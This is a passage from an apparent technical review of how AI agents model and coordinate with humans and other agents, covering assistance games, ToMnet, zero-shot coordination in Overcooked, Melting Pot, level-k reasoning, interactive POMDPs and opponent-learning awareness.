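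When this PPO assistant was also trained to predict the goal, its share of the house fell from 7% to 3%, so predicting the goal was not enough by itself. AssistanceZero used its predictions to plan by search, which seems to have mattered mainly during training, because the finished assistant did just as well without the search.

### Which model of the human works best?

The assistant also needs a realistic model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared the recorded actions with several models. Two models used reinforcement learning to learn to build the house well, and one of these was approximately rational, with some random noise in its choices. Others imitated the recordings. A third type, called piKL, combined imitation with planning.

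In the table, a lower prediction error means the model gave a higher probability to what people did when building alone. The last column shows how much of the house was finished after ten minutes.

| Model of the human | Prediction error | House completed |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
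| Real people | – | 80% |

In this task, the models based only on reward, which assume that people are noisily rational, were much more efficient than real people. They predicted people badly and produced the worst assistants. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but small errors accumulated and the simulated builder fell behind real people. The piKL model was almost as accurate as imitation and built at nearly the same speed as real people, and piKL models produced the best assistants overall.

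Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each person built the same house once for practice and then four more times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with an AI assistant trained to imitate the expert. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitating assistant. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections, such as when a person removed one or two wrongly placed blocks and the assistant often removed the others.

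This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from someone's actions and use it to help, but weaker evidence that assistance games are better than the usual ways of training AI assistants. The imitating assistant learned from only a few recordings, and the researchers did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers commonly use for chatbots. They also trained the assistant with a fixed model of the human, so the experiments did not test whether people learn to act more informatively when they have an assistant.

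### The Theory of Mind network

An observer can also learn how agents behave from examples, without assuming that they are rational. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes an influential early system of this kind, the Theory of Mind network (ToMnet), which was trained to watch many different agents and predict what each would do next.

ToMnet has three parts. The character network uses an agent's behaviour in past episodes to summarise what is distinctive about that agent, such as which object it usually seeks. The mental-state network summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The prediction network combines the two summaries with the current state to predict the agent's next action, the object it will eventually take and the places it will visit.

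In one experiment, each agent moved through a small grid with four objects and strongly preferred one of them. After observing an agent in a single past episode, ToMnet could predict its behaviour in a new grid. ToMnet did not receive the agents' rewards, but its character summaries grouped agents by their favourite object. When some agents received a large penalty for moving, ToMnet also learned to use distance in its predictions. If an agent had travelled far to reach an object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the same object again. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would again take whichever object was nearest.

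Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested whether ToMnet could predict the behaviour of an agent with a false belief. They based the test on the Sally-Anne task from child psychology, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away and a child has to say where the owner will look for it. In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite object but had to visit another location before returning to take it. When the agent reached that location, the objects sometimes changed places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, so it often missed the change and went back to where the object had been.

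ToMnet's input included the whole grid, even changes that the agents missed. It correctly predicted that agents would respond to changes they could see and mostly ignore those they could not, although it somewhat overestimated the effect of distant changes. It made similar predictions even when no objects had changed places during its training.

This test shows that ToMnet can predict the actions of agents with false beliefs, but not necessarily that it represents those beliefs. It might have learned only that an agent's behaviour depends on what is nearby and where the agent has been, which may be enough to predict the next action.

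In another experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet to state where an agent believed each object was. ToMnet learned to infer these beliefs from the agent's behaviour, but its training also required the correct answers, which came from agents that the researchers had trained to report their beliefs. As they acknowledge, an observer rarely has such direct access to another agent's mind. ToMnet also observed only agents that were alone in their environments. The researchers did not put such a network inside an agent that has to act with others, leaving that for future work.

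### Generalized intention modelling

More recent systems learn to predict other agents while learning to act on those predictions, but they differ in what they predict. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most useful prediction depends on the task. A player needs to predict the opponent's next move in rock-paper-scissors, but in chess it is also important to predict where the game is heading.

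Their system, MIX, has four separate networks. Each one receives only the agent's own observations and previous action, and learns to predict one of the following:

- the other agents' next actions
- what the other agents can currently see
- a future state of the game
- the agent's own total reward over the next few steps.

Each network produces a summary, e. MIX combines the four summaries into one,

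z = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + w₄e₄,

and gives the result to the agent's policy. The weights w can differ for each number in the summary, and the agent learns them while it learns to play, so it can rely most on whatever helps it earn reward. MIX uses centralised training with decentralised execution.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues call the combined summary a representation of intention, in a much broader sense than an agent's current goal or plan. MIX predicts actions and their consequences, along with what other agents can see, which is related to what they believe. One of its four predictions is about the agent's own reward, and it does not explicitly identify a goal. In the three games where the researchers checked, a simple classifier could use the summary to identify which opponent the agent was facing much more often than chance.

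The researchers compared MIX with three systems that make a fixed choice of what to predict. LIAM predicts others' actions and observations, MeLIBA predicts their actions, and OMG predicts a future state. They also tested an ordinary PPO agent that did not model others at all. There were four games:

- **Kuhn poker** is a tiny version of poker with two players and three cards. MIX and LIAM did best.
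- **Predator-prey** puts the agent among three predators, with a reward for touching exactly one of them and a penalty for touching more. MIX had its clearest advantage here. OMG did worse than the agent with no model of others in one version of the game.
- **Level-based foraging** has two agents that compete for food but must work together to collect the larger items. MIX generally did best, but OMG matched it when the other agents were similar to one another, and slightly beat it when those agents were also new.
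- **Football** has the agent try to score against six opponents. MIX did best.

No single prediction worked well in every game. An agent that predicted only its own future rewards did very well in predator-prey and foraging but struggled in Kuhn poker, where it was more useful to predict what the opponent could see, including the hidden card. In a version of the foraging game, MIX also did better than a single network trained to make all four predictions, so having more to learn from doesn't fully explain its advantage there.

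These results support the claim that agents should adapt what they predict to the task, but they provide little evidence about cooperation. Only foraging required agents to work together, and the evaluation measured the MIX agent's reward, not how well its partner did. An agent could increase its reward in that game by working with its partner or by reaching the easy food first. All the other agents had fixed policies, so they could not learn to hide their intentions.

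### When agents have a reason to mislead

Both players in an assistance game lose if the assistant misunderstands the human. An agent in a mixed-motive game may instead gain by misleading an observer, so its actions may be less reliable evidence of what it wants.

Suppose an observer thinks a fisher is equally likely to be a conserver, who wants to preserve the stock, or a raider, who plans to empty the lake later. Conservers take a small catch 90% of the time, and raiders who don't care what others think do so 10% of the time. After one small catch, the probability that the fisher is a conserver is 0.9. After two, it is about 0.99.

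Suppose raiders realise that other fishers will hold back if they think everyone is a conserver, leaving more fish to steal. A raider then has a reason to take small catches 90% of the time too, until it is ready to empty the lake. Small catches no longer distinguish raiders from conservers, so the probability should stay at 0.5. But an observer that has not noticed the change will still be 99% sure after two small catches that the fisher is a conserver, and further small catches will make it more confident.

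The observer mistakenly assumes that the fisher cares only about fish, when the fisher also cares about what the observer will conclude. A better model would include the fisher's beliefs about the observer, so the observer would have to reason about beliefs about beliefs.

Even an observer who knows how often others mislead may gain little from the knowledge. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one of three cards, a jack, a queen or a king. Suppose the agent holds the queen and passes, and the opponent bets. A sensible opponent with the king always bets here, but one with the jack might bet as a bluff. If it bluffs a third of the time, the probability that it has the jack is

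(1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.25.

Folding loses the agent 1 point. Calling wins 2 points against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1. The two choices are equally good, so the agent's accurate estimate does not help it choose. The agent should fold if the opponent bluffed less and call if it bluffed more. The opponents in the MIX experiments bluffed at fixed rates, which an agent could learn and exploit.

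In a mixed-motive game, some agents have a reason to want to be understood, unlike a bluffer in poker, which is a game of pure conflict. A conserver, for example, would like to prove that it is not a raider, but words and small catches can't prove this if a raider can easily copy them.

A costly signal can solve this problem. It is an action that reveals information because it would be too expensive for the wrong kind of agent to fake. The standard example is a good grade in a very difficult course, which is evidence of ability because a less able student would find it much harder to get. The signal works if

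cost to an honest agent < benefit of being trusted < cost to a dishonest agent.

Suppose the fishers can each give 12 tons of fish to a hatchery that will slowly increase the stock. A conserver expects to get 9 tons back over the years, so it would lose only 3. A raider who plans to empty the lake and leave would lose all 12. If being trusted is worth 10 tons to each of them, the conserver will contribute and the raider won't, so an observer can tell them apart from a single action.

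The two kinds of fisher have to lose different amounts by sending the signal. If the hatchery meant giving up only 8 tons, a raider would do it too, because being trusted is worth more than that to it. The observer also has to know roughly how much trust is worth to a raider. If a raider could steal an extra 15 tons by appearing honest, it would give up the original 12 tons, and the observer again couldn't tell it from a conserver.

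## How does an agent adapt to a partner it has never met?

A partner with the same goals and nothing to hide can still be hard to work with if it learned its habits with somebody else. Suppose two agents each walk to goal A or goal B and score only if they choose the same one:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

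In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. The copies soon settle on one goal, say A, and then neither has any reason to try B. Their choice is an arbitrary convention that works as long as everyone follows it. If half of all training runs settle on A and half on B, two agents from different runs will match only half the time. With ten such goals, they would match one time in ten.

Knowing the payoffs doesn't help, because the goals are interchangeable. A goal that stood out would help, even if it were slightly worse. Hu, Lerer and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with a game in which two players each score 1 if they choose the same one of nine options, or 0.9 if they both choose a tenth. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random score only 0.11 on average, so they do better if they both pick the tenth.

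In zero-shot coordination, an agent has to work with a new partner without further training. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for coordination with partners that learned by the same method in a separate training run. In ad hoc teamwork, the designer controls only one agent, and its partners may have learned in any way. Many researchers use "zero-shot coordination" for both settings, including tests with people. A test that pairs agents from separate training runs is called cross-play.

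### The Overcooked experiment

Self-play had produced expert players of go and other competitive games, where an opponent's mistake only helps the agent. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) expected self-play agents to do badly with people in cooperative games, because a partner's mistake hurts both players. To test this, they built the Overcooked environment, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points.

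The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train a model that imitates human players, and the other half to train a second such model, which stood in for a human in the tests. One agent learned by self-play and another by playing with a small population of other learning agents. A third, the human-aware agent, practised with the first imitation model.

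The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the stand-in human. The human-aware agent did much better with the stand-in than they did. Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. The human-aware agent had the highest average score in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of the others in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) when the researchers left out games in which people weren't trying to cooperate, but fell just short of significance (p = 0.06) when they included those games.

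The Coordination Ring kitchen has a corridor around a central counter. Self-play agents usually expected everyone to go round the counter in a particular direction, and they kept colliding with people who didn't until those people gave way. When carrying onions, the human-aware agent tended to adapt to the direction the person chose.

This suggests that the human-aware agent benefited from practising with a realistic partner, although it had no separate model of the human when it played. A wrong model could also make an agent play worse. A planning program did well when it had an exact model of the stand-in human, but it often got stuck in a loop when it used the other imitation model.

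Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that the agent may have benefited simply from seeing more varied situations, because the imitation model behaved less predictably than a self-play partner. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that an agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating.

### Training with varied partners

One way to prepare for strangers is to practise with many different partners. In a common method called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), developers train several self-play agents separately and save copies from early, middle and late in their training. They then train a new agent, the cooperator, with partners drawn at random from this collection. Its policy π should maximise

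J(π) = average over partners p of S(π, p),

where S is the team's score. In the game with two goals, a cooperator that always chose A would get only 0.5 on average with a balanced collection. It would do better by watching which way its partner walks and following.

Learning to adapt to a new partner usually requires a memory. In the Overcooked experiments by Mon-Williams and colleagues, some agents couldn't see their partners. Those that had trained with varied partners made an average of 9.4 soups per episode with new ones, compared with 5.8 for agents that had trained with a single partner and 1.1 for agents without a memory. In another test, where the agent could see its partner, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent gave the new partner a different job, and soup production recovered. Training with varied partners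 can therefore lead an agent to form an implicit model of its partner.

The agent may still fail with a kind of partner missing from the collection. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to make tomato soup with an FCP agent. The agent had practised with partners that made onion soup in different ways, but with none that had other preferences, so it added onions to the person's tomatoes and produced worthless soups.

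*PopGen* (2026) found that larger populations of training partners were more varied and improved the team's score with the worst unfamiliar partner. The average score also improved, but levelled off beyond four training partners. Average scores can conceal complete failures with some partners, as FCP agents scored zero with their worst partners in two environments, including Overcooked.

Training an agent with partners chosen for their differences can help it adapt to a new one. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used a method called CoMeDi to train a population to follow different conventions. In a study with 25 people, the resulting agent scored higher in Coordination Ring than an expert human partner did.

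### Identifying the partner's type

An agent can also compare its partner with types it already knows and choose a response to the closest one. It usually does this with Bayes' rule, as in goal inference, but considers possible policies instead of possible goals.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much this can matter with a signalling game. Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and presses one of four buttons. Bob sees which button she pressed and either guesses the number or passes. He gains 1 point for a right guess, loses 1 for a wrong guess and gets 0 for passing. They play 16 rounds, and Bob learns the number at the end of each one.

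Alice and Bob can use any of 24 codes that give each number its own button, and each self-play pair settles on one. Bob scores 16 with the Alice he trained with. If he uses the same code with an Alice from another training run, he is right about a quarter of the time and scores −8 on average. But if he passes the first time he sees each of three buttons, he can work out the whole code and score about 13.

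Ni and colleagues argue that a single cooperator trained with a large population often settles for a compromise that works reasonably well with everyone. Their system, TBS, trains several specialists instead:

1. It trains a varied population of agent pairs.
2. It groups pairs that can work with each other's members. If two pairs each score 100 normally and 40 after swapping partners, their similarity is 0.4.
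3. It trains one specialist to work with each group.
4. For each group, it trains a network to predict a partner's intention from what the agent has seen. Another network learns to do this for all groups together.
5. During a game, it finds the group whose network agrees most closely with the general one, and uses the specialist for that group.

The networks choose from 44 named intentions, such as picking up an onion from a particular pile. The training data define a partner's intention as the next thing it does with an object, which doesn't allow for partners that change their minds on the way.

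Ni and colleagues tested TBS in seven Overcooked kitchens with ten unfamiliar AI partners. It matched or beat a single cooperator in six kitchens when agents could see everything, and in all seven when they could see only part of the kitchen. Both systems trained with the same population of partners, so the variety of training partners doesn't explain the difference. TBS did worse without its method of selecting a specialist, which is good evidence that identifying the partner helped.

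The choice of intentions seems to have mattered less. Performance was similar with 11 intentions, 6 intentions, or networks that predicted only basic moves such as "up" and "left", although detailed intentions worked slightly better. The tests didn't include human partners or partners that adapt. TBS did best when it used a partner's whole history, which might not be true if the partner changed its strategy during the game.

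### One partner, many kitchens

Jha and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to work with strangers without training with varied partners at all. In their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), an agent trains only with itself but meets a different environment in each episode. Its policy should maximise

J(π) = average over environments m of S(π, π, m).

FCP varies the partner and keeps the environment fixed. CEC does the reverse, because an agent can't rely on a convention such as "go to the third square and turn left" if the kitchen keeps changing.

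The first test was a small game in which two agents must go to different goals. Self-play agents might learn that red goes up and blue goes down, and then fail with partners that learned the opposite. CEC agents, which trained with random starting positions and goals, scored 0.93 with unfamiliar partners in a layout they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for an ideal player. FCP agents learned to respond to different partners in the layout they trained on but failed when the goals moved.

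For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. They trained each agent for 3 billion steps. The CEC agents never trained in the five original kitchens, but in cross-play they did better there than agents that had. In 100 other new kitchens, FCP agents scored zero.

Eighty people then played in the two hardest of the original kitchens. CEC scored significantly higher with them than FCP did, but lower than E3T. E3T adds random moves to the partner's policy during training and learns to predict the partner's actions. Both FCP and E3T had trained in the test kitchens. People nevertheless rated CEC as the most adaptable and least frustrating partner, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that keeping out of a partner's way is a norm that works in many kitchens. They also note that adapting to people who play badly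 can lower the score.

Training in varied environments can therefore partly replace training with varied partners. It is less clear whether it can also replace a model of the partner. CEC agents without a memory never scored above zero in the small game, so an agent probably has to keep track of something during an episode to succeed, but this could be its partner or the layout.

CEC has other limits. When the small game had two pairs of goals instead of one, which gave the agents four successful strategies to choose from, CEC's score fell from 0.93 to 0.40, still better than FCP's 0.25. The Overcooked kitchens differed only in their layout, so the experiments don't show that an agent could learn a new recipe or new rules in the same way.

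### Varying both

Jha and colleagues tried combining the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's noisy partners to CEC, but the average score in the original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They think the combination needs larger networks and more training.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes training agents in virtual versions of an environment that block some of its states, while leaving the real environment unchanged. This exposes the agents to many kinds of imperfect partner, and they worked better with partners they had never met, including people.

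Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined the two directly. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), trains a population of CEC agents, saves copies from different stages, and then trains a cooperator with these partners in many environments. The cooperator also learns to predict the next state, with the loss

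L = −log p(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ),

where z is its memory of the episode and a is its own action. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so good predictions require information about both the partner and the environment.

Zhang and colleagues tested CECP on a task like the one at the start of this section, in which both agents must reach the same goal. CEC agents handled new goal locations well but did worse with new partners. When both were new, CEC agents scored about half as much as CECP agents. Varied environments therefore do not always prevent arbitrary conventions, even in a simple game.

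In Overcooked, 73 people each played with six agents. CECP had a significantly higher average score than every other method, including CEC and three population methods that had trained in the test kitchens. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. However, the study did not include E3T, which had scored higher than CEC with people in the earlier study.

Cross-play scores fell clearly when the researchers removed next-state prediction, so variety in training doesn't explain all of CECP's gain. CECP's partners also varied less in their behaviour than CoMeDi's, by the researchers' measure. But next-state prediction covers the partner and the environment together, so the experiment can't show how much predicting each one helped.

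Some evidence suggests the partner part was useful. A simple classifier could use CECP's memory to tell whether an AI partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the episode went on. It could not do this with a CEC agent's memory, which suggests CEC had worked well with people without keeping track of their skill. In one example, a CECP agent with a skilled partner put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to finish the other. With a less skilled partner, it was more likely to complete the other pot itself, so that at least one soup would cook. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the memory captures a partner's general skill better than its specific intentions.

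### ToM2Vec

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, trained a language model to predict what its partner is thinking. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but an agent can't normally read its partner's. It could write down a guess, but the researchers argue that this tends to commit it to a single explanation. ToM2Vec instead represents the partner's reasoning as ten lists of numbers, which can reflect several possibilities at once. It works as follows:

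1. Two copies of the model play together, and the partner writes out its reasoning.
2. The training program records the model's internal state at ten points in that text. Each state is a list of numbers, z.
3. The agent, which sees only its own information, produces ten lists of its own, ẑ.
4. Training brings the two sets closer together by reducing the loss L = 1 − (1/10) Σ cos(ẑₖ, zₖ).
5. When it plays, the agent produces its ten lists first and uses them in its own reasoning.

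The agent receives no reward for doing well at the task. The table compares four versions of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. The first has no extra training, the second is told to think about its partner, and the third learned to summarize its partner's reasoning.

| Task | Untrained | Instructed | Written summary | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, average score | 94.7 | 96.4 | 97.6 | 106.7 |
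| Negotiation, deals reached | 62% | 68% | 64% | 71% |
| Hanabi, score out of 25 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Decrypto, decoding a teammate's clues | 10.4% | 12.8% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Decrypto, intercepting a rival's clues | 87.4% | 88.2% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Collab Capture, success rate | 67% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Collab Escape, success rate | 75% | 75% | 67% | 92% |

The Overcooked result is the most convincing because ToM2Vec beat six alternatives in each of three kitchens, and 16 of the 18 differences were statistically significant. An agent that was told its partner's real intention and next action scored 117.7, so ToM2Vec achieved about half of the possible gain. The differences in the number of deals were not significant, and the Capture and Escape tests used only 6 and 12 games. ToM2Vec also became better at intercepting a rival's clues, so the same skill can also help an agent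 compete.

ToM2Vec trained only with copies of itself, but it did better than the original model with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked. Its average advantage was 17 points with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, and 8 with Gemma-4. The original model had already learned from a great deal of text by many different people, which may have made it easier to generalise despite the lack of varied training partners.

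The agent also got better at answering questions about its partner. It correctly identified the partner's intention 62% of the time, up from 53%, and what the partner thought the agent intended 52% of the time, up from 42%. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. These results support the view that the gain came from a better partner model. But Sivakumaran and colleagues did not test a version whose ten lists represented something else, such as the agent's own reasoning, so the extra computation may also have helped.

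### Melting Pot

Overcooked partners always share the same reward. Melting Pot, which Leibo, Dueñez-Guzman and colleagues introduced in 2021, also tests agents in social dilemmas and competitive games. It separates the physical environment, called the substrate, from the other agents in it. Developers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, usually by having each agent play with copies of itself. The test then adds a background population of fixed agents that the trained agents have never met.

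The test changes the proportion of strangers as well as their behaviour. Sometimes the agents under test are in the majority and must deal with a few newcomers, and sometimes they are the newcomers and must fit in with an established group. The score is the average reward of the agents under test.

The first version had more than 80 of these tests. Leibo and colleagues ran them on several standard learning algorithms and found that some agents that did well with their training partners did much worse with strangers. The Stag Hunt described earlier shows how this can happen. Two self-play agents that always hunt stag do as well as possible together, but if one of them joins a group that hunts hare, it loses out every time until it changes its behaviour.

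A high score in Melting Pot doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is cooperative, because the score excludes the background population's reward. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent scores higher by defecting against a stranger who cooperates.

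## What happens when the other agent is also predicting and learning?

The strangers in Melting Pot's tests have fixed policies, but many co-players try to predict the agent in turn and change their behaviour as they learn. The agent's best prediction then depends partly on what the co-player predicts, and the agent's own behaviour affects what the co-player learns.

### Level-k reasoning

In one game, many people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-k reasoning describes how many steps ahead each player thinks. Level-0 players choose at random, so their average is about 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and chooses two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and chooses about 22, and a level-3 player chooses about 15. A player who continued this reasoning forever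 would choose 0, which is everyone's choice in the Nash equilibrium.

The best depth of reasoning depends on the other players. If nearly everyone is at level 1, the target is 22. A level-2 player hits it, a level-3 player misses by 7, and the level-1 players miss by 11. Someone who plays the equilibrium does worse than all three, missing by 22.

According to *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), earlier studies suggest that people typically reason about others no more than two levels deep, although they can follow many more.

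### Common knowledge

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that agents can come very close to common knowledge, the endless chain of knowing what others know, and still fail to cooperate.

The Stag Hunt can illustrate this. With the payoffs given earlier, a hunter should go after the stag only if the other is more than 55% likely to join in. Suppose there is a stag in the forest on half of all days, and only Row can see whether it is there. When it is, Row's phone automatically sends Column a message, but one message in ten goes missing. Row hunts the stag whenever it is there, and Column hunts it whenever a message arrives. Row can be 90% sure that Column will come, so hunting the stag is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.78 to Row on average. The arrangement works because Column, on getting a message, also knows that Row will come.

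Suppose the phones also confirm each message and each confirmation, until one goes missing. If Row gets no confirmation, either the first message went missing (probability 0.1) or Column's confirmation did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The probability that Column knows about the stag is therefore 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, so Row hunts hare. If Column's confirmation gets no answer, Column has the same doubt about whether Row received it, and knows that Row will hunt hare if it went missing. So Column hunts hare too.

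The same argument applies after any number of messages, because each hunter's last message goes unanswered. Hunters who follow this reasoning never hunt the stag, even though the extra messages tell them more about each other's knowledge. If they ignored the confirmations, they would meet nine times out of ten.

### Interactive POMDPs

Agents often have private information, so their beliefs change as they observe different things. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends a standard single-agent planning method, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), to such cases. In a POMDP, the agent cannot see the state of the environment, so it gives each possible state a probability and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each observation.

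The tiger game illustrates this. One door hides a prize and another hides a tiger. The agent gains 10 if it finds the prize and loses 100 if it finds the tiger. It can also lose 1 to listen for a growl, which it hears from the correct side 85% of the time. If p is the probability that a door hides the prize, opening it is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), which beats the −1 for listening only if p is above 0.9. One growl makes the agent only 85% sure, but two from the same side make it 97% sure, which is enough to open the other door.

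Suppose a second agent can also open doors, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever somebody does. An ordinary POMDP can include the second agent only as noise, such as a 20% chance that a door opens in each round. Two growls then leave the first agent 95% sure, because the tiger may have moved between them. But if the first agent knows that the second started listening at the same time, it can work out that the second had heard only one growl and would not have opened a door yet, so it can be 97% sure again.

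An interactive POMDP replaces the state s with a pair (s, m), where m is a model of the other agent. The model can be as simple as "chooses at random", or it can include the other agent's own beliefs and preferences, in which case the other agent is assumed to choose rationally. Those beliefs can be about the first agent, including what the first agent believes about the other agent, and so on.

The agent plans a best response to what it predicts other agents will do, without having to assume an equilibrium. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi see this as an advantage because a game may have many equilibria, and an equilibrium does not specify what a player should do if others depart from it. But with unlimited nesting of beliefs about other agents' beliefs, a computer can only approximate the best plan, so they also defined versions with a finite number of levels.

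Even these take a lot of computation. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, explain that the number of models grows exponentially with depth. If an agent considers 100 models of its co-player, and each of those contains 100 models of the agent, there are 10,000 models at the second level and a million at the third, and the agent has to work out what each one would do. Their method saves time by tracking a random sample of the possibilities, but it takes the same number of samples at each level, so the total still grows exponentially.

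Reasoning more levels deep about other agents takes much less computation if every agent can see the state, because there are no private beliefs about it to track and a planner can solve one level at a time. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes such a method, whose computation time grows only in proportion to the number of levels. It also uses the method to predict other agents when the state is partly hidden, which works best if those agents can in fact see the state quite well.

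### When partners reason to different depths

Mu and colleagues tested what happens when cooperating agents reason to different depths. They built their agents from a language model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, and gave each a fixed level of theory of mind (ToM). A ToM-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. A ToM-1 agent assumes that its partner is ToM-0, predicts the partner's action and responds to that prediction. A ToM-2 agent assumes that its partner is ToM-1.

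In the simplest task, two agents repeatedly choose A or B and each get 5 points if their choices differ. Suppose both have just chosen A. A ToM-0 agent switches to B, because B would have earned points against its partner's last choice. A ToM-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A ToM-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two ToM-1 agents therefore stay with A forever and score nothing, while a ToM-1 agent succeeds with a partner one level above or below it.

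Mu and colleagues call a pair aligned if its levels differ by exactly one. They also tested two navigation tasks in which agents had to avoid blocking each other, and a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. The table shows the range of average results across pairs, with 30 runs for each pair:

| Task | Misaligned pairs | Aligned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, remembering one round (points out of 75) | 0 | 75 |
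| A or B, remembering earlier rounds (points out of 75) | 0–22 | 75 |
| Navigation, wider grid (steps, limit 30) | 23.4–30 | 5.9–6.1 |
| Navigation, narrower grid (steps, limit 30) | 29.9–30 | 7.1–8.1 |
| Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 83.5–100 | 43.8–51.0 |

Greater depth did not help in itself. Two ToM-2 agents did about as badly as two ToM-0 agents in most of the tasks.

The researchers then built an adaptive agent that works out its partner's level. It predicts what a ToM-0, a ToM-1 and a ToM-2 partner would each do next, and keeps track of which predictions come true. One version always uses the level whose predictions have had the fewest errors so far. Another, called Hedge, chooses a level at random, favouring the more accurate ones. Both versions averaged at least 70 out of 75 with every fixed partner in the A-or-B game.

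When two adaptive agents met, the first version scored 0, apparently because both agents kept making the same adjustment at the same time. Hedge's random choices could break this symmetry, so it scored 68 with a copy of itself when it remembered one round and 64 when it remembered more. An agent that adapts well to a fixed partner may therefore fail with one that is also adapting.

These tasks may exaggerate the importance of depth, because most require the agents to break a tie between equally good options. When the researchers offered three choices instead of two and made the language model's choices more random, misaligned pairs scored between 41 and 66 with one-round memory, and one aligned pair scored only 47. When different types of agent played Overcooked together, the adaptive agents averaged about 48 and 49 steps, much the same as the 49 for a standard reinforcement learning agent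 with no explicit levels.

### Learning that anticipates learning

Two ordinary reinforcement learners usually end up defecting in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each treats the other as a fixed part of the environment, so neither accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method that does take this into account, known as LOLA. Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V¹ and V² be their expected total rewards. A "naive" learner changes θ¹ in the direction that most increases V¹(θ¹, θ²), as if θ² would stay the same. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

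V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²).

Here Δθ² is the next update the other agent will make if it is a naive learner. The gradient ∇₂V² is the direction in which changing θ² increases V² fastest, and η is the size of the step. For a small update,

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹.

Because Δθ² depends on θ¹, the agent can calculate how changing its own policy would change the other's update. This is what researchers mean by differentiating through the other agent's learning step. The resulting rule is

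change in θ¹ = δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²,

where δ is the agent's own step size. The first term is the naive update. The second combines how much the agent would gain from a change in the other's policy with how much it can influence that change. Foerster and colleagues left out one further term, which comes from the effect of θ¹ on ∇₂V¹, in order to focus on this influence.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, cooperating costs a player 0.5 and gives the other 1.5. Suppose Column cooperates in a fraction y of rounds. Row responds to a fraction x of Column's cooperative moves by cooperating, and always responds to defection by defecting. Over a long game, their average rewards per round are

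V(Row) = 1.5y − 0.5xy and V(Column) = 1.5xy − 0.5y.

A naive Row lowers x, because each favour it returns reduces its payoff by 0.5. Column learns to cooperate more only if x is above 1/3, so once x falls below that, Column learns to defect and both end up with nothing.

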